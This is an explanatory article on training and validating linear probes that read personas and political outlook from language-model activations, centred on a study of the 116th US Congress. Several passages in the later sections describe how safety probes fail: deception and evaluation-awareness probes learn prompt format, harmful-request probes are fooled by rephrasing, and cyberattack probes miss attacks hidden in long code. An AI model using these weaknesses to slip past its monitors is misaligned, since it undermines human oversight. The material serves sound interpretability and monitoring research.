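# Linear probes and the personas language models adopt when asked to write as a particular person

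## Personas, activations and linear probes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the voice of a particular person. If a user types "Write a statement on immigration as Senator Elizabeth Warren," the model will produce a few paragraphs that sound roughly like a Democrat from Massachusetts. If the user names Ted Cruz instead, the model will argue the opposite position. The person, group or outlook that the user asks for is the model's *persona*.

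Something inside the model must differ between the two cases, since the replies differ. The model might have a compact internal representation of the senator's outlook that affects its replies on immigration, taxes and abortion alike. Or it might have only a large stock of phrases that tend to follow each name. Researchers try to find out by recording the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt and checking whether a simple formula, called a *linear probe*, can recover the senator's politics from them.

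### From a prompt to activations

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 5,120 numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any point the vector is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers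 unless one of them cancels it.

For the Warren request, the model computes its first word from the vector at the last token of the prompt. That token may be a colon or a word like "that", which by itself carries no information about Warren. Information about the senator can reach that position only through attention heads, which read it from earlier positions, around the name, and add it to the stream at later ones.

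The last step is the *unembedding*. The model has one vector for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies each of these vectors, entry by entry, with the final residual-stream vector and adds up the products to get a score for that token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The system draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

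*Activations* are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. A researcher can take them from the residual stream after any layer, or from the output of a single head before it is added to the stream. Llama-2-7b-chat, a smaller relative of the model above, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads, each with its own output at every token.

### What a linear probe does

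A linear probe takes the activations x₁, x₂, … at one such place and predicts a label from their weighted sum:

ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x's come from the language model, and the researcher chooses the weights θ so that the predictions ŷ come close to the right answers on a set of labelled prompts. The label might be a score for how conservative a senator's voting record is, which Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) predicted in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether someone is over 64, a logistic function converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Choosing these weights does not change the language model.

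If the probe also predicts well on cases that were not used to choose the weights, the label is *decodable* at that place in the model. Testing on separate cases matters because, with thousands of activations and a few hundred senators, it is easy to find weights that work by luck. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method. A probe can establish that information about the senator's politics is present, but it takes a different kind of experiment to find out whether the model uses that information when it writes.

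### Directions in activation space

The weights θ are also a vector, with as many entries as the activations, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The probe's prediction measures how far a set of activations lies along this arrow. If a probe for ideology works, the activations from Warren's prompt lie towards one end and those from Cruz's towards the other.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that neural networks in general store concepts this way. Its best-known illustration comes from older systems that gave each word a single vector. In these systems, starting at the vector for "king" and adding the step from "man" to "woman" leads to a point near "queen". The method was less reliable than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of word vectors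 reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

Still, there are decent reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. Much of what a transformer does is multiplication and addition, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that such operations can handle a feature with little distortion when it lies along a straight line. The unembedding is also a set of linear read-outs, one per token. But the mathematical results that build on the unembedding's linearity apply only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, and a persona probe may read any layer.

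The idea that features are directions remains a hypothesis. Its strong form, that *every* feature is a direction, is almost certainly false, because researchers have found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak form, that only *some* features are directions, has plenty of support, but hardly anything could refute it. Finding a direction for sentiment is little evidence that there is one for religion, and finding a direction in one model is little evidence that another model has it. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is definite only when its author names the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data. They also find that a good share of papers assume the hypothesis to justify their tools.

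A probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. In one experiment, researchers probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether the stone was *mine* or *yours*, from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The model had encoded the stones' colors relative to the player. A probe for "evangelical" could likewise fail because of how the feature was defined, even if the model represents the information.

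In practice, Kim and colleagues count a concept as linearly represented if linear probes predict it accurately and more flexible, non-linear probes do no better.

### Why a text predictor might represent authors

The usual explanation for why a model might represent a senator's outlook starts with training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The people who wrote that text disagree widely, so a good guess about how a pamphlet continues depends on who is writing it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that tries to prove that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person with that belief would believe, even though such people are presumably rare in the training data.

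Andreas tested the idea on a small scale with an invented encyclopedia that had three types of author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small LSTM (an older design than the transformer) on them without indicating who had written each one. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on articles held back from training. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type of author, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

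This result is clear, but it comes from a very simple setting, where author type is the main thing that varies between articles and takes only three values. A senator's outlook is far more complex, and Andreas acknowledges that the evidence from real models covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

A test on a real model gave a weaker result. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that reliable sources write alike, so a model could infer a truthful or untruthful persona from a question before answering it. They used a probe on the question alone to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was about 65%, where 100% is perfect. This is better than guessing but far below 98%, and they suspected that the signal came from the question's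 style or from a false assumption in it.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe role play without assuming anything about a model's internal workings, and compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. In their best example, a chatbot playing 20 questions claims to have an object in mind but normally hasn't settled on one. If asked to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. They suggest that a model similarly maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and that each new sentence narrows the range. If so, a probe applied to an obscure congressman's name might find little more than a generic Republican. Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no stance on whether the model explicitly represents any of these characters, which is the question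 persona probes address.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on the blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that learning to predict text forces a model to learn many personas. For example, nobody can continue a speech by Barack Obama well without some model of Obama. Later training then selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. As evidence, they cite experiments in which the same internal features respond to a trait in human characters and bring out that trait in the Assistant. They are unsure how complete the account is, and they note that the evidence may be biased. Features left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than features that arise later, in which case researchers would mostly find the kind that fits the theory.

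If the account is roughly right, a model asked to write as Senator Warren is already playing a character, the Assistant, and it seems to keep playing the Assistant while it writes as her. *Many Are My Names* (2026) broke a model's activations down into separate features and compared the Assistant with four role-play characters. All four kept a substantial core of Assistant features, including some tied to its identity, and grew more distinct from one another over successive layers. A probe for Warren therefore has to pick her out from a mixture, and her share of it may depend on the layer.

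### Persona, user and bystander

A longer prompt might read, "I'm a retired farmer of 72. Write a reply, as Elizabeth Warren, to Ted Cruz's speech on the border." It involves three people. Warren is the *adopted persona*, the identity the model has to take on. The farmer's age is a *user attribute*, something the model can learn about the person it is talking to. Cruz is only mentioned. A probe for "conservative" or "over 64" might respond to any of the three, and a high reading alone isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

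*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest work on user attributes. It describes probes trained on LLaMa2Chat-13B to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To take a reading, Chen and colleagues ended each conversation with a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and probed the residual stream at its last token. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time on held-out conversations. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself had generated all the conversations by playing users of each kind. The readings concern only the user. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards "low socioeconomic status", the chatbot told a user who had asked about getting to Hawaii that there were no direct flights, but it did not start to talk like a poor person itself.

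There is some evidence that a language model keeps the emotions of the parties in a conversation apart internally. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues in which they varied the feelings of the human and the Assistant independently. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotion. Unexpectedly, neither set was specific to the human or the Assistant, and the same pattern appeared when the speakers were just "Person 1" and "Person 2". If political outlook worked like this, a probe trained on what users reveal about themselves could completely miss the same outlook in an adopted persona, but politics may work differently from emotion.

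The same study gives a reason to doubt that a persona leaves a constant trace. The emotion directions tracked the feeling that was relevant at each point in the text, not a character's standing mood. Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a probe specifically to find a standing mood. It did well on held-out dialogues of the kind it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. They suggest that the model may instead retrieve the mood through its attention heads when it is relevant. An adopted persona could work the same way, with a trace that is strong at some tokens and absent at others.

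### Quoting, answering and writing

Researchers can ask for a persona in several ways, and these don't demand the same thing of the model.

One way to elicit a persona is to have the model quote a named person. Kim and colleagues ask the model for a statement by a given politician and begin its answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". Read literally, the speaker is a reporter who is about to quote the politician. The model can draw on what it has learned about the politician, such as their party, state and old speeches. So a probe may succeed because the model recalls the politician's party, much as it would for an encyclopedia entry, without taking up the politician's point of view in any richer sense.

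Asking a model to answer a survey question as a member of a group is different, because there is no individual to recall. For example, a model might be told that it is a 24-year-old Hindu woman and asked to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Young Hindu women disagree with each other, so there is no single right answer, and a good simulation should match the spread of their answers. The results can be compared numerically with those of a real poll.

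Free writing in the first person is the most demanding task because the model has to keep up the persona for hundreds of tokens. Everything the model writes also becomes part of its input, so halfway through an essay that denounces open borders, a probe can detect conservatism from the words already on the page. Only readings taken before the essay begins avoid this problem, and they provide the least evidence about whether the persona lasts.

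Three groups want to know what probes can recover about personas. Some social scientists use models as stand-ins for survey respondents and want to know whether the answers reflect anything inside the model. Developers want to monitor which character a model has slipped into. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic already runs probes for traits such as deception when it audits a model before release. Such probes often fail on material unlike their training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, improved generalization in two small models by first finding the directions that separate deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, from honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and then training the probes on those directions alone. The third group wants to test whether a model understands people who differ in politics or religion well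 enough to put their case as they would themselves, and hopes that probes will add to what the model's writing shows.

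## How a persona probe is trained and checked

To train a persona probe, a researcher needs a list of people or groups, a label for each, and access to a model's activations. Fitting the probe is routine statistics, but establishing why it scores well is harder, because a high score can come from the persona, the wording of the prompts, or luck.

### Training the probe

The researcher first chooses personas and labels. Kim and colleagues took the 552 lawmakers of the 116th US Congress, including the president, and labelled each with a DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists compute this score, which ranges from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), from voting records. For groups, the label may be a category such as "Hindu" or "over 64".

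The next step is to write the prompts. Kim and colleagues used one template and changed only the name. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, described each demographic group in the third person, in the first person, as a structured profile and in a question-and-answer format. A model may process these formats differently, so a result that holds for all four is better evidence about the persona than a result from one.

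The researcher then chooses which activations to record. In Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers, Robbani recorded activations for the last token of each prompt at 1,089 places: 33 points along the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward networks. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Mahadik and Skapars averaged over every token of the model's reply. An average depends less on any single token, but it can include tokens where the persona doesn't matter.

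Running the model on every prompt gives a table with one row per prompt and one column per activation. If the labels are categories, the usual choice for the probe is logistic regression. It computes a score s = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant, and turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible. With more than two categories, each gets its own score. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which probed for users' age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, included a "no information" category for texts with no evidence of the attribute, so the probe did not have to assign them to another category.

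If the labels are numbers, such as DW-NOMINATE scores, the usual choice is ridge regression. It picks the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

Here yᵢ is the true score of lawmaker i and xᵢ the activations from that lawmaker's prompt. The first term sums the squared errors. The second term penalizes large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ.

The penalty is there because activations are often strongly correlated. Suppose two of them are almost always equal. Weights of 1,000 and -999 then fit the training data about as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. But if the two activations differ by 0.01 in a new prompt, the large weights shift the prediction by about 10, on a scale that only runs from -1 to 1. The small weights shift it by 0.005. The penalty is about 2,000,000λ for the large weights and 0.5λ for the small ones, so ridge regression favors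 the small ones.

The penalty also makes it harder for a probe with thousands of activations to fit a few hundred lawmakers by chance. But if λ is too large, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe predicts nearly the same value for every lawmaker. Kim and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 1,000 and chose 1.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new cases. Kim and colleagues split the lawmakers at random into two halves, trained the probe on one half, predicted the scores of the other, and then swapped the halves. They measured success with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), with 0 meaning unrelated.

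### A probe that learns the template

Testing a persona probe on new people is not enough if the prompts also differ in some other way that correlates with the label.

In a hypothetical model with only two activations, liberal personas have a value of 2 on the first and conservative personas have a value of -2. The second activation depends only on the wording of the prompt, and is 3 for template A and -3 for template B. If a careless researcher prompts all the liberals with template A and all the conservatives with template B, the liberals end up at (2, 3) and the conservatives at (-2, -3).

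The simplest way to fit a probe is to subtract the average of one group from the average of the other and use the difference as the weights. Here the weights are (4, 6), and a positive score means "liberal" while a negative one means "conservative". A liberal prompted with template B sits at (2, -3) and scores 4 × 2 + 6 × (-3) = 8 - 18 = -10. The probe classifies this liberal as conservative because it has learned the template.

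If the researcher instead gives each template to half of each group, the averages are (2, 0) and (-2, 0), and the weights are (4, 0). This probe gets all four combinations right:

| Persona and template | Activations | Score with weights (4, 6) | Score with weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, template A | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Conservative, template B | (-2, -3) | -26 | -8 |
| Liberal, template B | (2, -3) | -10 | 8 |
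| Conservative, template A | (-2, 3) | 10 | -8 |

As long as liberals get template A and conservatives get template B, the faulty probe looks perfect, even on people who weren't in its training data. Ridge regression doesn't help, since on these data it gives weights in the same ratio of 2 to 3. Using one template for everybody removes the problem but doesn't show whether the probe works with any other wording.

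Several researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model is being evaluated, using benchmark questions as one class and ordinary chat messages as the other. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then rewrote ordinary chat messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations and missed every evaluation prompt written as casual conversation.

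Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, and the error rate on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. This is strong evidence that the first probe had learned the format, but weaker evidence that the second detects evaluation itself. Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue dataset to stand in for casual evaluation prompts, and tested the second probe on the same four sources it was trained on, so it may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

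### What each check rules out

Testing the probe on people who were not in its training set rules out that it has only memorised which names go with which labels. If each person appears in several templates, all of that person's prompts have to go in the same set. Otherwise Elizabeth Warren, for example, could be in both the training and the test set, and the probe could classify her test prompts correctly just by having memorised her label.

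*Held-out templates.* Training on three templates and testing on a fourth shows whether the probe works on a wording it wasn't trained on. If the templates are also balanced across the labels, this test exposes the mistake in the example above. Small changes of format can break a probe. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a probe that predicted when a web-browsing agent would choose a nonexistent action. The probe's predictions got much worse when the list of available actions changed from JSON format to a numbered list.

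To check a probe with shuffled labels, the researcher assigns the scores to lawmakers at random and repeats the whole procedure. If the new probe fails, the method doesn't simply find a pattern in any set of scores. Kim and colleagues got correlations of around 0.15 with shuffled scores, against about 0.85 for the best heads with real ones. But shuffling would not catch the template mistake. It breaks the link between label and template as well as the link between label and persona, so the shuffled probe fails even if the original probe learned the template instead of the persona.

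A control probe trained on fully shuffled labels can also be too easy to beat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would let a model solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and the real probes still did clearly better than the shuffled ones.

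A probe that predicts politicians' scores could do well by detecting only their party. If two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, a probe that gets everyone's party right but orders the members of each party at random will reach a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Kim and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 is therefore far above chance but only moderately above what party alone could give. Shuffling the scores within each party would show how much the probe detects beyond party.

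In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's success is due to its own capacity to memorise. They studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and remembering its label.

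A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate. The gap between the two tasks, which Hewitt and Liang call *selectivity*, was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the non-linear one. With so small a gap, the non-linear probe could have memorised nearly everything, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

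Selectivity is still a standard recommendation, for instance in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which use random labels, are trivial and unlike real language, and that a pure memoriser solves them best. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

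A control task is more informative for group personas than for individual ones. If the test set contains only new senators, the probe can't learn random labels for their names, so the control task becomes an ordinary label shuffle. With groups, a researcher can give "Baptist", "Hindu" and "atheist" arbitrary labels and see how easily the probe learns to tell the words apart.

A text-only baseline is a second classifier trained on the text of the prompt, without the model's activations. It keeps researchers from concluding that the model inferred something when the answer was plain from the vocabulary. Tsatsos, who studied probes for harmful requests, fitted a logistic regression to counts of the words and short letter sequences in each prompt. For politicians, the simplest such baseline uses only the name.

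Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. On a test set whose harmless requests deliberately contained alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. So the probes used information beyond the words, but how much varied with the model and the test set.

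Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The *floor* is the score that simple inputs, such as the words, already give. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, a probe that scores 0.6 is only a quarter of the way from floor to ceiling. Garg applied text-only floors to four well-known claims about what models represent: where places are, which stones lie on an Othello board, whether a statement is true, and what kind of person the user is. Some of the claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others.

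If a non-linear probe does much better than a linear one, the information is there but does not lie along a single direction. Without this comparison, a researcher might conclude that a model lacks information because a linear probe missed it, or call something a direction when it isn't one. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Kim and colleagues' best linear probe reached 0.854 and their best non-linear probe 0.855. The differences in their other two models were also small, with one favoring the linear probe and the other the non-linear probe. Given what Hewitt and Liang found, a non-linear probe that outperforms a linear one needs its own control.

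Picking the best of 1,024 heads calls for a correction, because the top score will be partly luck. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 51 of 1,024 useless heads would pass. With 552 lawmakers, the luckiest of them should reach a correlation of roughly 0.14, close to the 0.15 that Kim and colleagues got with shuffled labels. Luck therefore explains very little of their result.

The problem is much worse with fewer personas. Robbani, who worked with small sets of groups, found that the best head could reach 0.34 to 0.46 on noise alone. One remedy is to repeat the entire search many times with shuffled labels and compare the best result from the real labels with the best results from the shuffled ones. Another is to choose the head or layer on one part of the data and report its score on another. Tsatsos chose layers this way, without looking at the test prompts.

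### When the prompt contains the answer

Suppose the prompt is "You are a 70-year-old Baptist" and the probe reads its last token, which is "Baptist" or the last piece of that word. The vector at this position identifies the token even before the first layer, so the probe could detect the religion when the model goes on to ignore it. Probing a later token doesn't help much, because attention heads can copy the word's identity to later positions.

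Most of the checks above don't reveal this problem, because prompts about new Baptists or from new templates still contain the word "Baptist". The comparison with the words alone does reveal it. A text classifier gets every case right, so the probe can't do better, and a perfect probe score shows only that the model still represents the word.

One way around this is to probe for something the prompt leaves unstated, such as the party of a named senator, or the views on abortion of someone described only by age and religion. The prompt's words still carry a good deal of information about the unstated attribute. In the United States, "Baptist" by itself is evidence of a person's likely politics, so the text baseline has to include the stated attributes too, and the probe has to outperform it.

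A researcher can also train the probe on prompts that state the religion and test it on prompts that only hint at it, such as "Since I retired I've taught Sunday school." To succeed, the probe has to pick up something the two kinds of prompt share, but this might still be shallow, since "Sunday school" and "Baptist" often occur together in text. *Reading Between the Prompts* faced a related difficulty when examining whether models' replies reflected the user's group. It counted only explicit mentions of the group, because subtler signs might come from the topic of the conversation.

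The researcher can also take readings while the model writes. Kim and colleagues applied their probes token by token to essays that the model wrote without a persona, on subjects such as abortion. The readings turned liberal at "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" and conservative at "abortion is the intentional termination of a human life". This is good evidence that the probes had learned more than a list of lawmakers. But these phrases are recognisably liberal and conservative, so a word-counting classifier might have given similar readings. Kim and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

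A stricter design would give the model the same neutral passage, say about a train journey, after a prompt to speak as Warren and again after a prompt to speak as Cruz. Any difference in the probe's readings would then have to come from the persona prompt. Such a difference would show that information about the persona persists through the passage, but not that this information amounts to an outlook.

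### When conditions change

The checks so far mostly use prompts much like those in training. Testing on a different kind of text guards against calling a direction "conservatism" when it only reflects how the model processes lawmakers' names. Kim and colleagues did this by applying their probes, without retraining, to prompts about news outlets.

Probes often fail tests of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests in seven models. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on two other collections of malicious prompts. A simple classifier based on word counts was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, usually above 95%.

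Wang and colleagues then made the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy largely recovered. This is the same mistake as with templates A and B, except that here the probes relied on the phrasing of the request.

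Probes trained on short prompts can also fail on much longer ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. One, a linear probe, scored every token and averaged the scores. After training on short prompts, it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks within very long stretches of code. A few incriminating tokens barely change the average over a huge prompt.

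Using a probe's peak score instead of its average catches more long attacks but raises more false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues used the highest value of a running average, the linear probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A more elaborate probe, which used the highest-scoring short window and was also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 11% of those conversations.

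A persona probe's scores can be averaged over all the tokens in an essay, or the highest score can be used. If a persona leaves a strong trace at a few tokens and none at the others, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions, the average over a long essay may miss it. But almost any essay probably contains a token that a probe for a conservative persona would score highly, so using the highest score may produce false positives.

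A probe can fail under new conditions even when the information it was trained to detect is still present. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) looked at probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task did badly on others, yet new probes trained on each of those tasks did well. The information was still decodable, but its relation to the activations had changed. If a persona probe fails on a new kind of text, a researcher can run the same test by training a new probe on that text.

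Sometimes a probe scores lower on new data because the data contain less for it to find. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for an intermediate quantity they had to work out. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell too, and the probe still covered about four fifths of the distance from floor to ceiling. A persona probe could likewise score lower on an obscure congressman than on Warren because the model has less information about him.

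A probe can work about as well after its model is updated. Tsatsos trained probes on four models and applied them unchanged to later versions, which developers had trained further to chat or to reason. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests differed by 17 to 35 degrees between versions, but AUC on the main test set changed by less than 0.03. A persona probe might therefore work better after a model update than after a change in prompt wording, but this needs testing.

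### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe could pass all of these checks even if the model doesn't use the information when it writes. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the model and the probe separately, for different tasks. The probe's score measures what a classifier can extract from the activations, and the procedure doesn't test whether that information affects the model's writing. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes could predict a property that the model didn't need for its own task.

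To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. *Erasure* removes the information. *Steering* pushes the activations along the probe's direction. *Activation patching* replaces them with activations from another prompt.

Erasure starts from a direction u of length one and subtracts from each set of activations x the part that lies along it:

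x′ = x − (x·u)u

After this, every prompt scores zero along u. Other directions may also predict the label, so *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a probe, erases the direction it found, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label.

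Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text around them. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet when they erased this information from the last layer, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing parts of speech, which a probe could identify with 92% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy was practically unrelated to how much erasing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

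These figures are from tests where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its score by about one point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. So if erasing information does no harm, the model doesn't need it at that place for that task, but it may still use the information elsewhere or have another copy.

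Any damage to the activations can make a model worse, so an erasure that does harm also needs a control. Elazar and colleagues therefore erased the same number of random directions for comparison. In the part-of-speech test, this reduced accuracy only to 89.7%, so most of the loss from the original erasure came from removing the specific information.

Erasure also depends on the probe having found the right direction. In the example with two templates, erasing the faulty direction (4, 6) seems to remove the politics, because all of the researcher's own prompts move to (0, 0). But a liberal prompted with template B moves to about (2.8, -1.8), and a conservative prompted with template A moves to about (-2.8, 1.8), so their politics is as easy to read as before.

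To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. If the text becomes more conservative as the multiple grows, the direction has a causal effect on the output. Kim and colleagues added α·σ·θ to the output of each chosen head at every token, where θ is the head's probe direction, σ is the typical spread of its activations, and α sets the strength and sign of the steering.

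Steering can show more than a probe can, but it has two weaknesses. First, a strong push can produce activations that no real prompt would, so a model may respond to it without relying on the direction in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues found that the text became incoherent or thin when α went above 30 or below −30. Second, steering can work with a faulty direction. In the example, adding (4, 6) raises the first activation by 4, so the model would write more like a liberal, even though most of the direction relates to the template. Steering therefore needs tests on new formats too. In the study of the web-browsing agent, steering with the probe's direction prevented up to 85% of the invented actions, but it was much less effective when the format of the action list changed.

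Activation patching doesn't need a probe. The researcher runs the model on the Warren prompt, stores the activations at some place in the model, and copies them into the same place during a run on the Cruz prompt. If the reply becomes more liberal, the activations at that place influence the reply's politics. The copied activations come from a real prompt, so they are more natural than those that steering produces, but they may not fit well with the rest of the Cruz run.

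A patch carries over everything stored at that place, which may include Warren's name, state and way of speaking as well as her politics. Comparing different donors helps to separate these. If a patch from another liberal senator changes the reply in much the same way, the effect is more likely to come from their shared politics than from anything particular to Warren.

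## Probes for the politics of named people

Politicians are convenient personas to study first, because their voting records provide labels for the probes and their names don't state their party. Kim and colleagues' study of the 116th Congress is still the central one. It doesn't establish whether the probes detect a role the model has adopted or only information the model associates with a familiar name.

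### Decoding lawmakers' votes

Kim and colleagues used three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, a version of Llama 2 further trained on conversations. They trained a ridge probe for each of a model's 1,024 attention heads, using activations from the words "said that" at the end of the prompt, just before the model would start the quotation.

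On held-out lawmakers, the best heads reached Spearman correlations of 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Many heads in the middle layers, roughly layers 10 to 20, reached around 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations only to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885, which suggests that these heads carry similar information and make similar mistakes.

How much do these probes detect beyond party, which alone can give 0.75 when the two parties are equal in size? If a probe gets everyone's party right and also orders the members within each party, its overall correlation is

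ρ = 0.75 + 0.25w

where w is its correlation within a party. An overall correlation of 0.854 then corresponds to a w of about 0.42, and 0.885 to about 0.54. So the probes seem to order lawmakers moderately well within their parties, though Kim and colleagues didn't measure this directly.

They also report that the best heads' predictions account for 82–83% of the variance in the scores, but predictions based on party alone could do as well. If Democrats average −0.4 and Republicans 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party, roughly as in a recent Congress, then predicting the party average for everyone would account for 90% of the variance. The rank correlation is better evidence that the predictions capture differences within each party.

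Kim and colleagues also checked whether the heads hold so much information that a linear probe could fit any systematic label. They replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between the most liberal and the most conservative lawmaker. The best correlations dropped to between 0.53 and 0.56, still far above the 0.15 for shuffled scores. Party may explain why. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets a new score of 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96, so a probe that detects party can still do fairly well.

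### From lawmakers to news outlets

DW-NOMINATE scores are on the web, so a model could have memorised them. To test this, Kim and colleagues prompted the models with "[OUTLET] reported that" for each of the 400 most popular US news outlets. They applied the lawmaker probes without retraining and compared the predictions with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts rate each article together in groups of three, one from each side. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

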